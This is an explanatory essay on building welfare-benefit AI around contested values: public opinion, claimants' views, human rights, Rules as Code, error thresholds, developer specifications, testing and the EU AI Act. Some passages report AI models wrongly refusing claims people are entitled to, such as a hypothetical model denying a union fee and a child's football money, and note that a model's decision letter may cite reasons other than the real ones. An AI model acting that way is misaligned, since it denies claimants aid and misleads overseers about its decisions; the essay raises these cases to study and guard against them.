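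Only 15 to 17 per cent of the people invited took part. More importantly for a claims system, nobody asked them whether a carer should lose benefit or whether a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful payment. An agency could commission a survey that asked these questions, but it would then have to combine the answers.

Combining them may be impossible. Suppose a training course has one free place, and the public consists of three equal groups:

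- The first would give it to the neediest applicant, then to the one who has contributed most, then to the longest resident.
- The second ranks contribution first, residence second and need third.
- The third ranks residence first, need second and contribution third.

Two thirds of the public prefer need to contribution, two thirds prefer contribution to residence, and two thirds prefer residence to need. The majority's preferences form a cycle, much as some language models' rankings of homeless households did. Gabriel points to many such results. The most famous is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of mild conditions.

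Circles of this kind may be rare in practice, and a vote between two options can't produce one. Prejudice is a more common problem. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from their "external preferences" about what others should get. If some Germans want Syrians to wait longer and an agency counts that preference, Syrians lose out because other people think less of them. Dworkin argued that a government that counts such preferences fails to treat its citizens as equals.

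But nearly every opinion about welfare is about other people. Even a taxpayer's wish that strangers have enough to eat is an external preference, so a survey that excluded all such preferences would have few answers left. It is more workable for the agency to ignore only the preferences that the law forbids its officials to act on. Public opinion can then reasonably help it choose between lawful options, especially if the people surveyed have first heard how each option would affect claimants.

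### Claimants and the people who try to speak for them

People on benefits are a minority in a survey of the whole population, but they are the ones who go without money when the agency wrongly refuses a claim. They also know things about forms and waiting times that other people haven't had to learn. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested whether claimants want different things from AI than other people do, and whether other people can tell what claimants want.

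In their first two experiments, participants chose between a public servant and a faster AI system that wrongly refused more people. The Americans considered 36 combinations, in which AI shortened an eight-week wait by one to six weeks and raised wrongful refusals by 5 to 30 per cent. The British participants considered 20 similar combinations for Universal Credit. Both groups marked their preference for each combination on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely AI). Half the participants answered for themselves, and the other half had to take the opposite perspective, with claimants answering as non-claimants would and vice versa.

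| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| How much less willing claimants were to use AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

The British claimants' error was small enough to be due to chance. Non-claimants still guessed wrong despite a small bonus for each accurate answer. Having claimed other benefits in the past, knowing a claimant or expecting to become one made no detectable difference. This should worry any agency that relies on sympathetic officials to represent claimants' views.

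These gaps are modest. The British difference of 5.7 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation of people's answers when AI and public servants performed equally well, so it is no more striking than the differences between Estonia, Germany and Sweden. But claimants were less willing in all 56 combinations, and an overall average hides this. Because only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points from the claimants'. A system tuned to "the public" would therefore mostly reflect the views of non-claimants.

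In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, with no human alternative. Claimants gave errors about 9 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about half as much weight. The main difference was that faster decisions attracted claimants less, which suggests that they aren't simply more afraid of wrongful refusals. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. The experiment can't show what those are, because participants learned only about speed and errors.

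A claimant's right to appeal to a public servant hardly changed preferences either, although the British participants who read about it believed it existed. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that this measure slightly increased trust. It also reports that a follow-up is under way in Denmark, which matters because the existing results come from two countries with largely liberal welfare states.

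### Whether people who bear the errors should count for more

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This is a reason to give claimants' views extra weight. A difference between their views and other people's would not be enough to justify that. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies a related idea to the choice of principles for AI, the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength.

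A benefit decision matters much more to the claimant than to any one taxpayer. If an agency wrongly refuses the cleaner 600 euros, she may miss her rent. Wrongly paying her that amount takes less than a hundredth of a cent from each taxpayer in a country with ten million of them.

Taxpayers can answer that errors add up. A hundred thousand such payments would cost 60 million euros, or 6 euros per taxpayer, and the money could have gone to people with valid claims. They can also object that claimants would be judges in their own case, and that by the same reasoning landlords should get extra votes on housing benefit, since it pays the rent of many of their tenants.

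The objection succeeds against giving claimants extra power over how generous benefits should be, because everyone has an interest in how that money is divided. It is weaker against giving them more say over how the agency doubts, delays and questions people. A taxpayer loses little if a form gets shorter or claimants can phone a person, unless invalid claims rise as a result, which the agency can measure. In Maria's case, claimants should have a great deal of influence over how much proof she must provide that her father fell, but no special authority over whether carers receive benefit at all.

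Rawls's veil of ignorance leads to the same conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks people to choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) explains that many philosophers regard the resulting choice as fair because people can't favour themselves if they don't know who they are. Someone who might turn out to be either a taxpayer or a cleaner with rent due tomorrow would probably want protection against the cleaner's loss. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel similarly thinks that when a society's basic institutions use AI, they must pay particular attention to its effect on the worst-off.

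The agency needs actual claimants for this exercise, rather than officials imagining themselves as claimants. The veil removes self-interest but doesn't supply knowledge. Dong and colleagues found that people who weren't on benefits misjudged those who were, even when they had a financial reason to get it right. The claimants should include people the agency has refused and people who gave up halfway through the form, because a panel of successful claimants would leave out those who suffered the worst errors.

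### The minimum set by human rights

Human rights are supposed to protect claimants even when election results, opinion surveys and national tradition all go against them. In the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, states recognise everyone's right to social security, including social insurance. Sweden, Germany and Britain have ratified the treaty. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

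In 2008 the expert committee that monitors the covenant published General Comment 19 to explain what the right to social security requires. The comment is authoritative but, unlike the covenant, doesn't bind governments. It lists nine areas that social security should cover, including sickness, old age, unemployment, disability and the cost of raising children. States may use contributory insurance, universal benefits or targeted assistance, so all three welfare traditions are acceptable in principle.

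At a minimum, a state must ensure that every individual and family can obtain essential health care, basic shelter, water and sanitation, food and the most basic forms of education. If it can't afford this for every risk, it must consult widely and choose which risks to cover first. Beyond this minimum, the covenant obliges states to realise the right progressively, using the resources they have.

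The comment is more specific about procedure. It requires the conditions for a benefit to be reasonable, proportionate and transparent. An agency may reduce or stop a payment only on reasonable grounds set out in national law, and it must give people notice, information and a legal remedy. Robodebt would have failed this test. Foreigners who have paid contributions should be able to benefit from them or get them back when they leave, which protects the Indian nurse regardless of German public opinion.

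Gabriel regards human rights as a promising basis for AI because people in many cultures support them for different reasons. But he also says that rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave most choices open, while rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have much less support. Social security is a right to goods and services. Even where governments accept it, a right to minimum food and shelter can't determine whether Maria should lose 10 per cent of her benefit or nothing.

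Gabriel also finds it unclear how human rights translate into guidance for AI, because they mainly govern what states owe individuals. This doubt matters less when a state agency uses AI to decide a person's benefit, because the question is then what the state owes that person.

Courts can also derive more from a right to a minimum than its wording suggests. In 2019 Germany's constitutional court reviewed sanctions on means-tested unemployment benefit, relying on human dignity and the constitution's commitment to a social state. It allowed cuts of 30 per cent but rejected cuts of 60 or 100 per cent under the law at the time. It also objected that officials had to impose the cut even in exceptional hardship. A rules engine that applied a fixed penalty without exceptions would have the same defect. The ruling doesn't bind other countries, but it shows that a right to a minimum can limit both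 the size of a sanction and how an agency automates it.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Developers often say they aim to build AI that does what people intend, or that is helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that both descriptions are incomplete and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. They propose that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, because a pluralistic society can justify those principles to people with different beliefs.

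"Be helpful" is poor guidance for an AI in a benefit office when helping a caseworker clear her queue means sending a claimant another form. In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society. The user is often the caseworker, so the claimant, who has the most to lose, appears only as a member of society. An agency that adopted this scheme would do well to include claimants as a separate party.

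Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues reach a similar view from a different starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. On this view, software that decides benefits should behave more like a good official than a good personal assistant.

Critics can ask who decides that a process is fair. If that takes another process, the same question applies to that one, and so on without end. Gabriel acknowledges in his 2020 article that choosing a voting method raises this problem. A process that gave everyone a hearing could still produce a cruel rule.

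In a working democracy, an agency that needs a fair process for settling competing claims can start from parliament, tribunals and public consultation, and repair their known faults, such as leaving out claimants and residents who can't vote. Human rights then exclude some results, however fair the process was. Treating claims fairly is therefore more a way of deciding how to use the four sources than a fifth source of values.

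Even when people agree on general principles, those principles rarely settle how they should be applied, as Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. The paper cites findings that people who compare AI answers often face cases in which the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. People could agree to "respect family responsibilities" through an admirable process and still not have settled whether Maria should have phoned the office before calling an ambulance.

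### A Swedish office with an American model

Suppose a Swedish municipality uses a language model to draft decisions on social assistance, and the model's defaults come largely from American text. A mother on assistance asks the municipality to cover her trade union fee and the 1,500 kronor her ten-year-old daughter needs to stay in her football team. The model recommends refusing both requests. It treats the union fee as a private choice and the football as a luxury, suggests that the mother try a local charity, and mentions that she resigned from her last job.

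Swedish social assistance has long covered the reasonable cost of belonging to a union and an unemployment fund, so the model has made a legal error about the union fee. The football money is harder, because the municipality has to judge whether a reasonable standard of living includes it.

Swedish tradition can support either granting or refusing the girl's request. One can argue that the point of the Swedish model is that nobody in the changing room should be able to tell whose mother is on benefits. But Sweden has insisted on work for just as long, and social assistance descends from poor relief, not from the universal benefits the country is known for. A social worker who refuses the money to keep assistance below wages is also following a Swedish tradition. Knowing the tradition would stop the municipality from dismissing the request as absurd, but wouldn't settle whether to grant it.

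The three-country survey does not cover football fees. The municipality could ask residents, and their answers would be relevant to how it spends local taxes. It would have to disregard any preference for children with Swedish names. It would also have to ask about the daughter as well as the mother, since people who disapprove of resigning may not want a ten-year-old to suffer for it.

Claimants could provide information that the model and most residents lack, such as what happens to a child who drops out of the team, or how many parents would give up if the office demanded three documents for 1,500 kronor. The municipality would have to ask its own claimants, because American and British answers about faster decisions can't replace theirs. It should give their evidence heavy weight when choosing the form, and treat it as ordinary testimony when setting the amount.

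General Comment 19 doesn't list football among the essentials. But Sweden made the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child part of its own law in 2020, so officials must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration. The model's draft fails to do this because it discussed only the mother. That duty doesn't guarantee payment, since the municipality may find that the girl could play at school for free.

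A defensible decision would start from the child's interests, use what claimants know about the harm a refusal can do, and rest on a published policy that the elected council has approved. The council could pay for one activity per child, or for none except in special circumstances. Under either policy, the mother would have a reason for the decision and someone to hold responsible for it.

The American default gives her neither, and that would be true even if the model had recommended paying. Nobody who answers to the mother chose this default, so even a generous one could disappear with the supplier's next update and leave her with nothing to appeal to. This is a better objection than the relativist's, which is that the default isn't Swedish. Razeghi warns that many of a model's choices appear only in the responses it generates once it is in use, so an audit of other text can miss them.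 The municipality should therefore test the model on requests its own residents make, including those about football.

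## Writing contested welfare values into a system

A municipality that decides to pay for one activity per child still has to write that decision into its software. An agency can do this in five places, and each suits some values better than others.

| Where the agency sets the value | What it can express well | What it expresses badly |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules in code | Ages, dates, income limits | "Good reason" and unforeseen cases |
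| Error costs in a risk score | How many honest claimants to delay for each invalid claim found | Who should have a claim at all |
| Written instructions to a language model | Priorities, exceptions, examples | Anything that must never vary |
| Training on chosen judgments | Distinctions people recognise but can't put into words | Which value produced a given answer |
| Rules for passing a case to a person | That the agency has left a question open | How the person should answer it |

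### Turning eligibility rules into code

Rules as Code is the practice of publishing an official version of a law that computers can run. It works well for a condition such as "household income under €1,800 a month", but for a condition such as "good reason", a programmer has to substitute a list of accepted reasons or leave a space for an official's answer.

Writing this code by hand is slow, so agencies want language models to do it. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025) describes four experiments by Georgetown University researchers on American food aid and Medicaid.

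In the first, two chatbots and the model GPT-4o answered questions about eligibility. The two reviewers, who were not experts in state policy, rated the answers about 4 out of 5 for being current and state-specific, but only about 3 for completeness. For the second, the researchers supplied the states' policy manuals. GPT-4o's answers were then mostly accurate but still left out a great deal. Its answers about food aid in Georgia averaged 1.7 out of 5 for completeness, and one listed being aged 53 to 59 as the first condition, apparently because the model had picked up a passage about work rules.

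In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of rules that people had prepared. Without the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania or Texas. With them, it got nearly every rule right, and it made one of its mistakes because the researchers' collection lacked the relevant text.

In the fourth, GPT-4o wrote a program to determine whether someone applying for food aid in Georgia had to register for work. A short prompt produced code that crashed, and a detailed one produced partly correct code. Working in stages, from a summary to plain-language logic to code, gave the worst results. The summary dropped the exemptions for people in their fifties who were medically unfit or caring for a young child. The next stage exempted every carer without checking whom they cared for. Either mistake would change who has to look for work without any legislator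 having decided to do so.

Those models are now old. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that OpenAI's later o3 did best on tax cases when it translated the facts and some of the rules into a logic program. Results on real government systems are less impressive. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 turn Dutch environmental law into 95 decision models of the kind citizens use to check whether they need a permit. On average, the generated models gave the same result as the government's own in 51 to 53 per cent of test scenarios. Graus switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and gave it only one example, so current systems could probably do better.

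The most useful help was a list of the questions the program should ask and the results it could give. Someone who knows the law has to write that list, and their choices about what to include already reflect values. For example, if the list leaves out why Maria left her job, the program can't take her reason into account.

Newer models have also improved at explaining benefits, which is a different skill from writing code. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports marked progress over 18 months on one difficult question about asset limits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers 459 food aid scenarios, and the best model scored 77 per cent in October 2026. In the original study, published that June, models averaged 28 per cent when they had to answer immediately, 33 per cent with web search and 53 per cent when they could ask follow-up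 questions. Often, their main difficulty was knowing too little about the claimant.

### Whose reading of the law the code contains

A program can pass every test and still misapply the law if the person who wrote the tests misread the statute in the same way. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, avoided this by comparing code with records of what organisations had done. The code determined which South Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and Bae checked it against 10,901 yearly disclosures by the companies themselves.

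One clause let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Adding it and a related rule to the code raised the code's agreement with the disclosures from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. Lawyers could read the clause in two ways for the period after that date. In the 189 cases where the two readings gave different answers, the disclosures matched Bae's reading 130 times. Benefit laws often contain similar clauses, for instance when parliament cuts a payment but lets existing claimants keep the old rate.

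A reading of the law can match an agency's established practice and still be unlawful, as income averaging was under Robodebt. An agency therefore needs to check its reading against tribunal decisions as well as its own records. It should also have at least two people encode a disputed provision separately. Bae cites an Australian study in which legally trained coders produced different versions of the same copyright law unless they had first agreed on its key terms. If the coders' versions differ, somebody with authority should decide how to read the provision.

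### Error costs and written instructions

An agency can use the threshold formula to state how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful payment. That ratio doesn't determine which facts are fair to use, so removing nationality from a risk score requires a separate decision.

Written instructions can express much more. A sentence such as "care for a close relative in an emergency is a good reason" covers a fall, a stroke and many other situations that nobody listed. But a language model may apply the sentence inconsistently, and correcting this can cause new mistakes.

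Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, where A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B. Their company, Aethis, is developing a rules engine for such decisions, so they have a commercial interest in the result. On an invented law about certifying spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly in March 2026 and wrongly refused the other seven. It was then run ten more times on each of those seven cases and got them wrong every time. When the researchers told the model to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly refused only four cases but wrongly approved 20, and its accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 per cent.

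The new instruction prevented three wrongful refusals but added 20 wrongful approvals, so it was an improvement for anyone who considers a wrongful refusal more than 20/3, or about 6.7, times as bad as a wrongful approval. An agency that considers it nine times as bad should prefer the version with the new instruction, even though it is less accurate.

By April, most of the seven failures had disappeared, but the model's name had not changed. A minister who approved the system's behaviour in March would have been responsible for different behaviour a month later. Although this change was an improvement, a later one could make the behaviour worse.

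The company's own engine got all 225 cases in the wider test right. That shows the engine applied the rules its designers had written, which is valuable, but it can't show that the designers had read a real statute correctly.

### Training on chosen judgments

Some values are easier to demonstrate than to define. Experienced caseworkers may agree on which explanations for a missed interview are convincing without being able to write a rule for identifying them. An agency can train a model on such judgments, but it has to choose whose judgments to use and decide what to do when they disagree.

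Averaging judges' answers can produce a rule that none of them holds. Suppose half the judges give priority to need and half to contributions, and three people want one training place. Anna scores 10 for need and 0 for contributions, Ben scores 0 and 10, and Carl scores 6 and 6. The first group would choose Anna and the second would choose Ben. A model that averages the two scores gives Anna and Ben 5 each and Carl 6, so Carl gets the place although he was neither group's first choice.

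*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model meant to avoid this when aid organisations decide whom to help first. The model keeps eight separate sets of priorities and weights them by information about the person judging. So far, Nowak has trained it only on an artificial population whose preferences he wrote himself. It recovered those preferences well, which shows that the method can work, but the experiment provides no evidence about real people's values. Someone would still have to decide whose priorities apply to a particular claim.

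### Queues and handovers to a caseworker

Nowak's system may build a queue for a person to review, but it may not reject anyone. This rule protects people less than it seems to when the money runs out before the end of the queue. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of dividing a scarce resource. Strict ranking serves everyone in the first group before anyone in the second, while weighted shares reserve part of the budget for each group.

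In an invented example, 80 people have severe need, 100 have moderate need and 120 have mild need. The weighted version reserves 50 per cent of the training places for people with severe need, 30 per cent for those with moderate need and 20 per cent for those with mild need.

| Chance of a place | Severe need | Moderate need | Mild need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 100 places | 100% | 20% | 0% |
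| Strict ranking, 50 places | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted shares, 100 places | 63% | 30% | 17% |
| Weighted shares, 50 places | 31% | 15% | 8% |

Halving the budget halves everyone's chance under weighted shares, but leaves the moderate group with no chance under strict ranking. That outcome is acceptable to someone who thinks the worst-off always come first, but not to someone who thinks every eligible person should have some chance. A developer who chooses strict ranking because it is easier to program has decided between these views for the agency.

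Rules for passing a case to a person need a trigger that doesn't depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. Defining the trigger by the legal question, for example by sending a caseworker every refusal that depends on why someone left a job, is safer than sending every case in which the model gives different answers on two runs. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the same seven spacecraft cases on all ten runs, so comparing two runs would have missed them.

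### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to handle disagreement about values. These could apply when someone asks whether a carer should lose benefit for missing an interview.

- Overton pluralism: the model sets out the range of reasonable answers, with the case for each.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a view that somebody has specified, such as "unpaid care counts as work".
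- Distributional pluralism: the model's answers match a population's. If 60 per cent of people would excuse the carer, the model excuses her in 60 per cent of runs.

A binding decision calls for steerable pluralism, with the system steered to the view set out in law and published policy. The instruction "Decide as a Swede would" is too vague, because Swedes disagree. Distributional pluralism would decide Maria's claim by chance, so two daughters with identical emergencies could get different results. Showing several answers doesn't help either, because the office has to decide whether to pay her.

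When the system gives advice, by contrast, showing several defensible answers helps both an official drafting a policy on carers and a claimant preparing an appeal on a point that tribunals haven't settled. But if the law is clear, a list of perspectives would only confuse a claimant who wants to know whether she qualifies. Matching a population's spread of views is useful mainly for consultation, for instance to predict where the public will divide before the agency pays for a survey. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching that spread, so the prediction shouldn't replace the survey.

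### What developers let an agency change

An agency that steers a commercial model works within the developer's published rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Businesses and agencies that build on Claude, which the constitution calls operators, can change or restrict many of Claude's defaults. Claude should generally follow their instructions if a legitimate organisation could plausibly have a reason for them.

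Operators may not turn Claude against its users' basic interests. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not take part in illegal discrimination against them. These protections are strongest for claimants when they are the users. When a caseworker is the user, the claimant is a third party, and Claude should consider the claimant's interests but need not follow their instructions.

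OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest-ranked rules. The instructions of the developer, which here would be the agency, rank below those rules and above the user's instructions. Many other rules are defaults that the agency can replace.

Both documents would let an agency choose need, contribution or residence as the basis for a claim and decide how much proof to require. Neither covers carers or missing payslips, so an agency that gives no instructions about them gets the model's defaults. Both documents describe how the developer intends a model to behave, but the model may not behave that way. Separate usage policies can be stricter. OpenAI's October 2025 policies, for instance, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions about essential government services without human review.

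### Maria's claim under three specifications

The short specifications below are invented examples, one for each tradition's favoured ground. The percentage after each ratio is the minimum probability that a claim is valid before the agency pays it.

| | Liberal: need | Conservative-corporatist: contribution | Social-democratic: residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground of claim | Household income under €1,800 a month and savings under €10,000 | Contributions in 12 of the last 30 months and good cause for leaving work | Lawful residence and care for a sick relative |
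| Harm of wrongful denial to wrongful payment | 4 to 1 (20%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 2 to 1 (33%) |
| Burden of proof | Claimant shows her income and savings; agency shows that a partner lives with her | Agency supplies the contribution record; claimant explains why she left | Agency checks residence; claimant supplies a doctor's note |
| Reserved for a caseworker | Whether two people are a couple | Whether she had good cause | Whether she provides enough care |
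| Reasons in the letter | Whose income counted, how much, and the limit | Months counted, months missing, and how to correct the record | Which condition she meets or fails, and what services are available |

The ratios reflect an assumption about what a refused claimant has left to live on. A person wrongly refused a means-tested benefit may have nothing, whereas someone refused an insurance payment may still qualify for social assistance. The ratios don't follow from the traditions themselves, because the evidence that each tradition has its own threshold is weak, so another agency could swap them without departing from its country's tradition.

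As before, Maria fails the need rule because of her partner's pay and the contribution rule because she is four months short, so no caseworker considers whether she had good cause to resign. She qualifies under the residence specification once a caseworker accepts that she provides enough care. Her partner's pay should appear only in the need rule's letter. If it appeared in the contribution rule's letter, the agency would have reason to suspect that the model was applying the wrong test.

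Now suppose Maria's partner moved out last week and she has no document to prove it. Her contributions and her father's illness are unchanged, so the contribution and residence results stay the same. Under the need specification she qualifies if she is telling the truth, and a caseworker has to decide whether the couple has separated. If 60 per cent of similar statements have proved true, that exceeds the 20 per cent threshold, so the agency pays her while the caseworker investigates.

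If the same agency had considered a wrongful payment three times as bad as a wrongful denial, the threshold would have been 75 per cent, and Maria would have had to wait and been unable to pay this month's rent. Both versions apply the same means test and belong to the same tradition. They differ only in one line, which sets how bad each error is relative to the other.

The 60 per cent figure also describes other people, not Maria. Paying her provisionally because of it does her no wrong, but refusing her because of it would hold other claimants' false statements against her. The specification could therefore allow such figures as grounds for provisional payment but not for refusal.

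### Testing whether a model follows its specification

An agency can change one fact at a time in a test file and write down beforehand what should happen. The changes below all start from Maria's original claim, before her partner moved out.

| Change to the file | Need | Contribution | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's pay falls to €1,500 | Refused becomes paid | Still refused | Still paid |
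| Contributions rise to 12 months | Still refused | Refused becomes a caseworker's decision | Still paid |
| Her father recovers | Still refused | Still refused | Paid becomes refused |
| Her employer dismissed her for misconduct | Still refused | Still refused | Still paid |

The cells where nothing should change are as important as the others. If a model has the preference for blameless claimants that Lukk found, it might pass the first three rows and then refuse the dismissed woman under the residence rule, where the reason she lost her job is irrelevant. The agency should hide the changes it is testing among ordinary differences between files, because models in Lukk's study treated people more equally when only the name differed.

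Models got all 43 cases right on one of Simpson and colleagues' simpler tests, but the test is so small that their true accuracy could still be about 92 per cent. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 similar claims a year would make about 8,000 mistakes. The agency should repeat the tests after every supplier update and, given what happened between March and April, on a regular schedule even when the supplier hasn't announced a change.

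The reasons given in the letters need to be tested separately. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used 50 hearing decisions about CalFresh, California's food aid program. A language model translated the regulations and the agency's explanations into formal logic, and a program called a solver checked whether they were consistent. In one case, the agency had stopped a single person's food aid because their monthly income of $2,678 exceeded the limit of $2,082, and the solver found that explanation consistent with the regulations.

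The researchers created bad explanations by keeping the stated reason and reversing the decision, so that too high an income became the reason for payment. The system distinguished good explanations from bad ones about 98 per cent of the time. It was less reliable at identifying which rule a bad explanation had broken.

Reversing the decision creates an obvious contradiction, but a real letter is more likely to quote the correct limit and count the lodger's wages by mistake. The letter may also give a legally sound reason that played no part in the model's decision. The agency can check this by changing the fact cited in the letter. If the letter cites the partner's income and the model still refuses Maria after that income is removed from the file, the letter left out at least part of the real reason.

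### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this work from 2 December 2027, after a 2026 amendment postponed the duties from August 2026. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use the systems to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. As Nowak notes, a charity that runs its own aid programme falls outside this category unless it acts on an authority's behalf.

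Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body must report the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

The Act also requires human oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. This requirement is sensible, but the Los Angeles caseworkers who followed wrong suggestions were also free to ignore them. An agency should therefore plant mistakes and measure how often its overseers catch them. People significantly affected by a decision can ask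 for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Software that only executes rules written entirely by people does not count as AI under the Act, so these duties would not apply to it or, probably, to a scheme like Robodebt. The Act can also exempt AI that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, though never if it profiles people. Other laws still apply to exempt systems, including the GDPR and national rules on automated decisions.

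An agency could comply with the Act under any of the three specifications for Maria. It would have to identify the harm of a wrongful denial in its assessment, but the Act leaves the weight given to that harm to national law and policy.

### Who signs and what the agency publishes

Different parts of a specification need approval from different people and institutions. Parliament decides the ground of a claim. The minister should approve the error ratio, because statutes rarely contain one and voters can hold a minister responsible for it. Government lawyers have to confirm that the burden of proof matches the statute and the tribunals' decisions. The head of the agency can decide which questions go to caseworkers, after asking both caseworkers and claimants where the software tends to go wrong. The supplier should certify only that the agency is using the version it tested.

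A public record of changes might contain this entry: "Version 14. A wrongful denial now counts three times as much as a wrongful payment, down from four. The payment threshold rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Of 2,000 past claims, 31 that the agency would have paid at once would now wait." The minister's name and the date would follow. Most readers will learn more from the 31 claims than from the ratio. A supplier's update also needs an entry if it changes any result, even when nobody has edited the instructions.

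Agencies often object that publication helps people cheat. Sweden's social insurance agency made this argument about its risk profile. The argument has some force for investigation methods, since anyone who knew that an agency never checked claims under €500 could claim €499. Agencies can give those details to an auditor instead of publishing them. The argument has little force for the ground of a claim or the error ratio, since a carer who applies after learning from the specification that she qualifies isn't cheating.

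### Whether vagueness was better

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about principles can often live together by agreeing on particular results and leaving the principles unstated. For example, legislators who prize work and legislators who prize family duty can both vote for a law that excuses absences for a "good reason". Once a specification states how sick a father must be to justify an absence, one side has publicly lost and has a reason to reopen the dispute.

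Vague wording also lets practice change without new legislation. Bae examined German rules under which hospitals need a minimum number of cases to perform certain treatments. Insurers could refuse a hospital that expected to reach the minimum if they had "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the treatments rose from 34 to 64 per cent. Bae's data don't show why, and the hospitals may have changed. But a program that copied the first year's decisions would have kept applying a standard that insurers no longer used.

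One reply is that software has to do something with every file, so leaving the specification unwritten only hides the choice. This is convincing for the missing payslip, where the system will either pay or wait, but less so for "good reason", because the agency can leave that decision to officials and let them go on disagreeing.

Vagueness also does harm, mostly to claimants. Legislators could accept an undefined "good reason" because none of them had to guess whether leaving for the hospital would cost a tenth of their income. Claimants also can't challenge a policy that exists only in officials' habits.

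A specification can record that a question is open. The entry for carers might read: "Not decided. A caseworker decides and gives reasons. The agency publishes a summary of the decisions every six months." If nearly all caseworkers accept a parent's medical emergency as an excuse, the agency can make that a rule and leave routine hospital visits to caseworkers' judgment. Each rule could have a review date but stay in force until someone replaced it. Otherwise, if the agency missed the date, the model would revert to its defaults.
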